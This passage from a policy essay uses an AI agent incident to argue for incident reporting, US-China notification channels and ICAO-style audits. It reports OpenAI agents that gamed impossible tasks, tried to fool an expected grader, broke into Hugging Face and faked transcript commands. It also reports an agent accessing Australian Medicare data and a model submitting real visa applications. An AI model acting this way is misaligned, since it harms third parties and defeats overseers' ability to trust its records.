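The agents found another flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found some Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about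 it on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then invited two people from METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviewed nine researchers.

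Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them, so they looked for ways to fool it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. Other developers can use this finding, for instance by removing impossible tasks from their own tests.

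But OpenAI controlled much of the inquiry. It agreed to seven questions, and the investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. They could not run the main model involved, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. Apart from the basic terms of the engagement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they mention, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

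The records were less reliable than an airliner's flight recorder, whose stored data the crew cannot rewrite. These agents researched how to edit their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all in small and obvious experiments. The researchers saw no agent succeed in deleting its records, though they couldn't rule it out. They also had so much to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis.

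The biggest gap compared with Annex 13 was that no independent body had a legal right to lead the investigation. Hugging Face ran its own inquiry but had no guaranteed place in OpenAI's or the outside one. Nobody was responsible for making recommendations that OpenAI or a regulator would have to answer, and no regulator could apply a remedy across the industry. OpenAI did well on speed, though. It and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended.

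METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Companies have a reason to resist incident reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. US law deals with this in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends trying similar protection for AI developers that report early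 and openly.

Anonymity would be harder to copy from aviation. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made the mistake because there are so many pilots, but only a few companies could have written a report about a thousand frontier agents. A confidential reporting system for AI might therefore have to restrict who sees the reports, which would also limit how many people learn from them.

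### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so that case did not need an international procedure. A case in Australia was a more serious test. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent there opened non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says no personal health records were involved. It learnt of the access in August, while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

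Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and that the news took a further nine days after the email to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI therefore took up to eight weeks to notice the breach and at least four more to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline would mainly shorten the delay between noticing the breach and reporting it. Noticing it sooner would require better monitoring, and a known Australian contact point for such warnings could have prevented the nine-day delay.

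OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He accepted that this was wrong and that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

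OpenAI seems to have improved since. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, the company told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. But this disclosure was still voluntary, and OpenAI supports a mandatory rule partly because it would clarify what governments expect.

### Which reporting duties cross borders?

Several governments already have rules on reporting AI or cybersecurity incidents, though none of them is a treaty.

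| Rule | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents, mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days | State emergency office |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if somebody may be about to die or suffer serious injury | State financial regulator; police or a similar body for the 24-hour warning |
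| **European Union, AI Act** | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **US federal guidance** (October 2026) | Agents overstepping their operator's controls, and near misses | Voluntary | Standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies |
| **China, cybersecurity rules** (since November 2025) | Significant cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI is involved | 1 to 4 hours in most cases | Chinese authorities |

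A short reporting deadline is of little use if the definition of an incident excludes what happened. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been hurt and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

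When the deadline starts also matters. New York's 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If this rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, though the report would have gone to New York.

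The federal guidance has the most useful definition of an incident. It covers an agent that takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer applies it to an Anthropic model that could not load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model, so a rule about cyberattacks might have missed this. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but the official it put in charge was still designing the procedure in October. By late November, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would require reports.

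Some of these laws apply to foreign companies. New York's covers models operating wholly or partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the EU's covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market. But the reports go to the authorities that made the rule. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's may send a report to several countries, all of them EU members. None of these rules gives Australia a right to be told that an American company's agent has opened its files. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September would not help Australia either, because it is for those two countries.

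An agreement to fill this gap could start with notification. Each government could name a contact point and require its developers to report an incident to the affected country within a fixed time, even if they don't yet know the cause. Notification would reveal much less than an investigation. The transcripts from Hugging Face, for example, contain working methods for breaking into a company, and a government would hesitate to give such records to a rival. Friendly countries could go further and give each other's investigators the rights of an accredited representative, including access to the records and a chance to comment on the findings.

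## Hotlines and warnings between governments

OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, even though Australia is an American ally. A warning between rivals has to arrive faster, and the receiver may suspect a trick. Governments that set up a warning channel therefore agree in advance which events require a message, who sends it and who must answer. They can also make warnings easier to check, although the other side may still not believe them.

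The United States and the Soviet Union built most of the well-known channels for use between themselves, but any state can join the convention adopted after the Chernobyl accident.

| Channel | What triggers a message | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotline (1963)** | A leader's own judgement in a crisis | Operators in Washington and Moscow, on behalf of the leaders |
| **Nuclear accidents agreement (1971)** | Unexplained nuclear incidents or missile-warning signals that could create a risk of nuclear war; some planned missile tests | The hotline, if the message is urgent |
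| **Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972)** | Dangerous encounters between ships or aircraft; planned activities that endanger shipping | Ships' crews and naval attachés |
| **Convention on Early Notification (1986)** | A nuclear accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect safety there | National contact points and the IAEA |
| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987)** | Missile launches and other events listed in treaties; since 2013, cyber incidents | Duty staff in the US State Department and the Soviet, later Russian, defence ministry |

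### Why believe a rival's message?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. A hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963. It carried typed text, which gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding than a phone call. Operators tested it every hour.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. American carriers sent aircraft towards it, and Soviet commanders might have mistaken them for a strike on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Kosygin could check what Johnson told him. War on the Rocks notes that the United States used the line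 again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

A message is only informative if a liar would be less likely to send it. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that the other government would admit to 90% of real accidents, and would falsely claim an accident in 25% of deliberate attacks. (These numbers are invented.) Once an admission arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

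0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 6%

If attackers claimed an accident 90% of the time, the chance would stay at 20%, so the message would be useless. Lying becomes less attractive when a message must include facts that the receiver can check and an attacker would want to hide, such as which accounts the agent has taken over.

Silence then becomes suspicious too. With the original numbers, the chance of a deliberate attack rises to about 65% if no message comes. That is dangerous if the other government doesn't know about the incident yet. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and nobody in Washington could have sent a warning before then.

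### False alarms that neither side reported

Under the 1971 agreement, each side must tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. This applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that would have to report the event decides whether it could, even when reporting it would be embarrassing.

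On 9 November 1979 a training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain, but only after the press had reported the error. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the incident did not become public until the 1990s. A government that reported either error to the other side would have admitted that its warning system was faulty, and might have shown the enemy how to fool it.

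The government of a country where AI is developed would be in much the same position. To warn others, it would have to admit that its country's most advanced systems had escaped control, and the details might show how to cause another escape.

### Routine contact

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement forbade them to simulate attacks on each other and gave them signals for announcing their manoeuvres. Each side sent its complaints through naval attachés. Delegations from the two navies met every year to review the past year's incidents, often with charts and photographs. The meetings attracted little publicity and continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1983 shooting down of the Korean airliner.

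American officers reported far fewer dangerous encounters after 1972, though both governments also wanted better relations at the time. The agreement could not prevent deliberate contact. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that Moscow claimed.

Most messages sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are routine, which is probably a strength. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged about 25,000 notifications between 2011 and 2023, mostly about where missiles and bombers were. The centers' staff therefore used the line every day and would have noticed quickly if it had stopped working. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it stopped sending those notifications but said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

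The two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Moscow denied any interference. The channel delivered the American accusation but had no procedure for settling whether it was true.

### The convention after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive contamination on their shoes. Within months, states negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and opened it for signature on 26 September. It entered into force just a month later, on 27 October, because it needed the consent of only three states.

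The convention requires a notice to give the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, the likely spread of the radiation and the measures taken. A government sends what it has straight away and adds the rest later. It must also answer requests for more information and keep a contact point available. Notices about AI incidents would need similar rules, especially the permission to report before anyone understands the cause.

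The weak point is again the threshold for notification. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

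Neighbours with detectors can pick up radiation, but intrusions by AI agents are easier to miss, so a government would be more tempted to stay silent about them.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China already had a presidential hotline and an agreement on military consultations at sea when a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. China released the crew after eleven days, once Washington had delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

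On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing had suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore the hotline, but they have made little use of it.

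The equipment worked in both cases, so better equipment would not have helped. One common explanation is that Chinese officers and diplomats cannot say anything important until the party leadership has decided on a position, which takes time in a crisis. Another is that Chinese leaders withdraw military contact when they are angry, whereas American officials think contact matters most then.

China also had less to gain than the Soviet Union did. Soviet and American ships shadowed each other all over the world, but the ships and aircraft patrolling near China are mostly American. Beijing may see a channel that makes those patrols safer as help for the side causing the problem. China has been more willing to give warning when it controls the event and its timing. For example, it gave the United States some advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

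AI accidents may be a more acceptable hotline topic for China, because its developers' agents could also escape and it would want a way to explain the escapes. However, the best-documented escapes so far involve American companies.

Military officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News. In September the two governments had agreed to finish preparing a memorandum on the subject. The AI channel is separate from this effort.

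### What the two governments agreed in September

The AI talks go back to the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who think the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but that also gives China a reason to say little.

In September, American negotiators proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The exchange took place during that month's trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, also chaired the AI talks.

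The two governments then published separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments promise a bilateral communication channel, for "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese text.

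CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which gives the Chinese version, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference matters little as long as Washington treats the two terms as synonyms. But researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could claim that the agent responsible was not superintelligent.

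The lack of any definition of an incident is more serious. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House text has none, and Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither September text includes rules for how a receiver must protect secret information in a warning.

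Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

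If an American agent did in China what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare, Triolo's trigger would require a warning and Chan's probably would not. Chan's higher threshold would produce fewer messages, which busy officials would take more seriously. But the hotline might go unused for years, and a government might not report an intrusion while it was still harmless and could be stopped. A two-level system, with routine notices between technical staff and a separate alarm for leaders, would avoid some of these problems. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

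### Did the November exchange take place?

Xi and Trump discussed AI's safety risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they both thought at least some minimal limits would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

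The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements included the leaders' understanding on military decisions.

The formal dialogue was apparently separate from the summit. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. It is unclear whether that session went ahead. If it did, the accounts of the November talks mention neither its results nor an opening date for the channel.

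Running the dialogue through trade negotiators has an advantage, because Bessent and He meet often and their leaders listen to them. But it also ties AI safety to the dispute over chips. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. A government that wanted to retaliate could suspend the AI talks, much as Beijing suspended the military hotline in 2022.

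### A notice about an escaped agent

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an AI agent when it breaks out of its sandbox and gets into the computers of a Chinese port operator. Eight hours later, the developer's staff notice unusual traffic. They cut off the agent's access, save the records and report the escape to the US government within another two hours, though reporting is voluntary under current federal guidance. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, since a government can pass on only what it knows.

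American technical staff check the records and decide that the escape meets the threshold. Within an hour they send a notice, which might say:

- An AI agent from an American company entered these systems at these times, without authorisation from the company or the US government.
- It used these accounts and network addresses, and it may still have access through them.
- The company has stopped the original agent. Nobody knows yet whether it left copies or other software behind.
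- The next update will come in six hours, and this office will answer questions before then.

The notice omits the model's design and the way the agent escaped. But the Chinese staff may work out from the list of accounts which flaw let the agent in, and could use the same flaw elsewhere. American intelligence agencies might also object because, if they had secret access to the same port's computers, the search for the agent could expose them.

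The Chinese duty officer replies within half an hour to confirm receipt. The officer is not accepting any explanation or assigning blame, so should be able to reply without asking the leadership. Without that authority, the channel has the same problem as the calls in 2001. Chinese engineers then look for the listed accounts, block them and compare the port's records with the notice.

Four hours later, China sends a fuller reply. It confirms the intrusion, reports a fifth account that was not on the American list, and asks whether that account belonged to the agent. The American staff need to answer honestly, even if they have to say they don't know, because a confident answer that proved wrong would make the rest of the notice look false.

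The researcher Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The notice can't prove that the intrusion wasn't deliberate, but it can help the port remove the agent, which an attacker would be reluctant to do. China could also check whether the traffic stopped when the Americans said it would, but not whether a copy was still running on another server.

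Timing is the larger problem. In this example, China hears about the agent eleven hours after it got in, even though the company and both governments acted quickly. So the channel would do more to prevent mistaken retaliation than to prevent the damage.

### Confidence-building before arms control

War on the Rocks argues that the September arrangement makes sense as a confidence-building measure, since it restrains neither country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. Such measures are easier to agree on than limits. They also give each side expectations about normal behaviour, so unusual behaviour may serve as an early warning.

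Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, though he thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead.

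Fear of nuclear war drove both the hotline of 1963 and the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. People who want a treaty can point out that the hotline came first, but that doesn't show it led to the limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and that states easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

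The White House wants to keep the AI dialogue narrow. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

A hotline is well suited to preventing one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It does much less about an AI system that nobody can control, because by the time one government has something to report, the other may be unable to help. To address that danger, governments would have to agree on what happens before a system is in use. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the US-China dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

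## Common safety standards and audits of states

Governments that want common rules on what AI developers must do before releasing a system can look to civil aviation, which has had common safety rules since the 1940s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets these rules but has no authority over airlines or manufacturers. It addresses its standards to states, which write them into their own laws and enforce them on their own companies. If a state does this badly, ICAO can say so publicly, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine anyone.

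### How a standard becomes binding

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, covering subjects from pilots' eyesight to runway lights. The standards are binding, and the recommended practices are advisory. ICAO says that a new standard usually takes about two years to get from proposal to adoption. Panels of specialists draft the text, governments comment on it, and ICAO's Council adopts it if two thirds of the Council's 36 states vote in favor. ICAO's full membership elects the Council every three years.

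Governments then have three months to object. Under ICAO's timetable, the standard takes effect about four months after the vote unless a majority objects, and states must apply it four months later. With 193 members, it would take 97 objections to stop a standard, and ICAO reported that this had not happened in more than 70 years. An ICAO standard therefore binds a state that does nothing, without the ratification that a treaty requires.

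However, a state can opt out of a standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a government that cannot or will not follow one must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. An EU legal text on EU Monitor therefore describes the standards as binding "within the limits" of the convention. Many states are bad at filing these differences, so nobody knows exactly how uniform the world's rules are. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for finding and reporting differences, and 80% have trouble publishing the significant ones in the handbook that foreign pilots rely on.

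If a state opts out of a standard, other states may refuse its certificates. Article 33, the basis of mutual recognition, does not oblige a state to accept a foreign certificate unless the rules it was issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards. China's civil aviation law repeats this condition almost word for word. An aircraft or pilot that falls short of a standard may still fly at home, but needs permission to enter another country.

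An American court enforced Article 33 against the United States. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA grounded American DC-10s and banned foreign ones from US airspace. European regulators inspected their own DC-10s and soon let them fly again, but the FAA kept its ban for several more weeks. British Caledonian sued, and in 1981 an appeals court ruled that the FAA had violated Article 33 because the agency had not found that the foreign certificates fell below ICAO's minimum standards.

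### ICAO's audits

For about fifty years, ICAO adopted standards without regularly checking whether states applied them. It began compulsory audits in 1999, after fatal accidents had become more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s. These audits, carried out under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, examine eight "critical elements" of a government's system for supervising aviation. Until recently, auditors used a list of 790 questions. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

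The table shows the average scores of 159 states.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aviation law** | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| **Detailed regulations** | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| **A working authority with enough money and staff** | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| **Qualified technical staff** | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| **Guidance and tools for inspectors** | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| **Licensing and certification** | 69.4% | 74.0% |
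| **Continuing inspections** | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| **Getting safety problems fixed** | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five elements, which a government can mostly achieve by passing laws and training people, rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The last three, which require it to supervise companies, rose by only 3.7 points. Among the subjects audited, states do worst at investigating accidents, averaging 56%.

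ICAO reported in July 2026 that the overall average reached 69% in 2025. ICAO also publishes each state's score, and governments seem to care about the result. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigerian officials celebrated in April when the country's score rose from 70% to 91%. But that rise came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a state has corrected faults found earlier. Such a mission is much more likely than a new audit to raise a score.

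ICAO also audits states slowly. Its *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists only 20 audit activities in 2025, with seven postponements. At that rate, visiting every member once would take nearly ten years. The programme's new deputy director says ICAO needs to consider time limits for old results, though it has not decided on any.

### The American audit

The United States began auditing other countries' aviation oversight several years before ICAO's audits became compulsory. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The FAA then began to examine whether foreign governments were supervising their airlines properly. These examinations became the International Aviation Safety Assessment, which now measures countries against ICAO's eight critical elements. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)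 Program*, the FAA assesses a country's authorities, not its individual airlines.

The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it passes the assessment and Category 2 if it fails. Costa Rica had held Category 1 since 1996, but the FAA downgraded it in 2019 after a new assessment. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. A Category 2 rating also bars American partner airlines from selling seats on the country's airlines under American flight numbers. The penalty affects all of the country's airlines, however careful they are, which gives the careful ones a reason to press their government for better inspectors.

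The two audits can reinforce each other. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand, whose aviation authority had issued licences to airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines that spring, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. ICAO removed its warning in 2017, but Thailand did not regain its earlier FAA rating until 2025.

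Restricting access to the American market only works on countries that need that market more than the United States needs them. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) puts Bangladesh in Category 2, which has kept the country's national airline from resuming flights to New York. No other country could put similar pressure on the United States.

### Do the audits make flying safer?

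The evidence for these programmes is more limited than their reputation suggests. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites the fact that 90% of rated countries had reached Category 1 as broad evidence of effectiveness. But the FAA awards the ratings itself, and it rates only countries whose airlines serve the United States, want to serve it, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The figure suggests that governments respond to the assessment, but it does not measure accidents.

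ICAO compared repeat audits of states between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the average gain of five points as a sign that audits work. That may be right, but more than 40% of scores fell, so the audits did not reliably raise them, and there is no comparison group of unaudited states.

ICAO has also compared the actual number of fatal accidents with an estimate of how many there would have been, given each year's traffic, if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest yearly level from 1975 to 1999. The actual number has fallen since the audits began. However, flying had been getting safer for decades before 1999, so a fair estimate would have assumed that the rate would keep falling. ICAO itself attributes part of the decline to better technology and other measures.

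A better test would follow countries after a failed audit and compare their accidents with those of similar countries that passed. This would be hard because fatal accidents are now so rare. There were four worldwide in 2025, so nearly every country had none, whether its regulator was good or bad. The best argument for the audits is therefore indirect. They find specific faults that could plausibly cause accidents, such as a shortage of qualified inspectors, and they make governments explain what they will do about them.

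### Rivals join late

The Soviet Union was invited to the Chicago conference in 1944 but recalled its delegation at the last moment, officially because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were attending. It joined ICAO only in 1970, when it was already flying to New York under a 1966 bilateral agreement with the United States. The People's Republic of China took part from 1974, after ICAO had stopped recognising the government in Taiwan as China's representative.

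ICAO was able to start without its members' main rivals. Its founders could write the rules among themselves, and the latecomers accepted them because they wanted to fly abroad. By contrast, an AI agreement that China stayed out of for a quarter of a century would fail to serve about half of its purpose.

American cooperation with China on aviation safety was unusually productive. Three crashes in China between July 1992 and June 1994 killed more than 400 people. China modelled many of its aviation regulations on American ones, and the FAA and Boeing trained Chinese inspectors, pilots and managers. In 2004 the two countries added a cooperation programme funded by the US government and American companies. From August 2010 to March 2022, Chinese airlines had no fatal passenger crashes, although China had become the world's second-largest aviation market. A China Eastern Boeing 737 then crashed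 in Guangxi, killing 132 people. In 2025 China's regulator declined to release its findings, citing national security.

The cooperation was only part of the reason flying in China became safer. Chinese airlines also replaced Soviet-built aircraft with new Boeings and Airbuses, and the government held back airlines that grew too fast. But the American help probably mattered, since Chinese regulators had learned much of the system they enforced from the FAA.

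Both countries gained from this, and neither had to reveal much, since cockpit procedures and inspection manuals are not military secrets. Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in China, and a crash there would have hurt its reputation everywhere. Cooperation became harder once China started building its own airliners. The FAA observed China's regulator certifying the ARJ21, a regional jet, to assess the regulator's abilities, but the FAA never certified the aircraft. In practice, recognition of large airliners has been mostly one-way, with China accepting American designs.

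### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under mutual recognition, a fault that one country's check misses spreads to every country that relies on that check. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. Indonesia and Ethiopia had issued the certificates for the individual aircraft, but they relied on the FAA's approval of the design, as did almost every other country.

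After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots what to do and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. European regulators followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA had said it was waiting for data linking the two accidents. Two crashes of a new model within five months were reason enough for China to ground it, though some people suspected a political motive because China was in a trade dispute with the United States.

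That year China also joined a panel of regulators from nine foreign authorities, which the FAA convened to review how it had certified the MAX. The panel found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of MCAS, partly because Boeing had described it piecemeal. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after American regulators did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

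An ICAO audit was unlikely to catch this. The United States had scored over 90% in its 2007 audit. Auditors check whether a state has laws, trained engineers and a procedure for certifying designs, all of which the FAA had, but not whether its engineers have understood a particular piece of software.

AI regulators would have a similar problem, and probably a worse one, because only the developer knows a new model well. A government that accepted another's certificate would need enough experts of its own to question the certificate, and the legal power to suspend a model before the certifying country agreed that anything was wrong.

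### A proposal to certify countries

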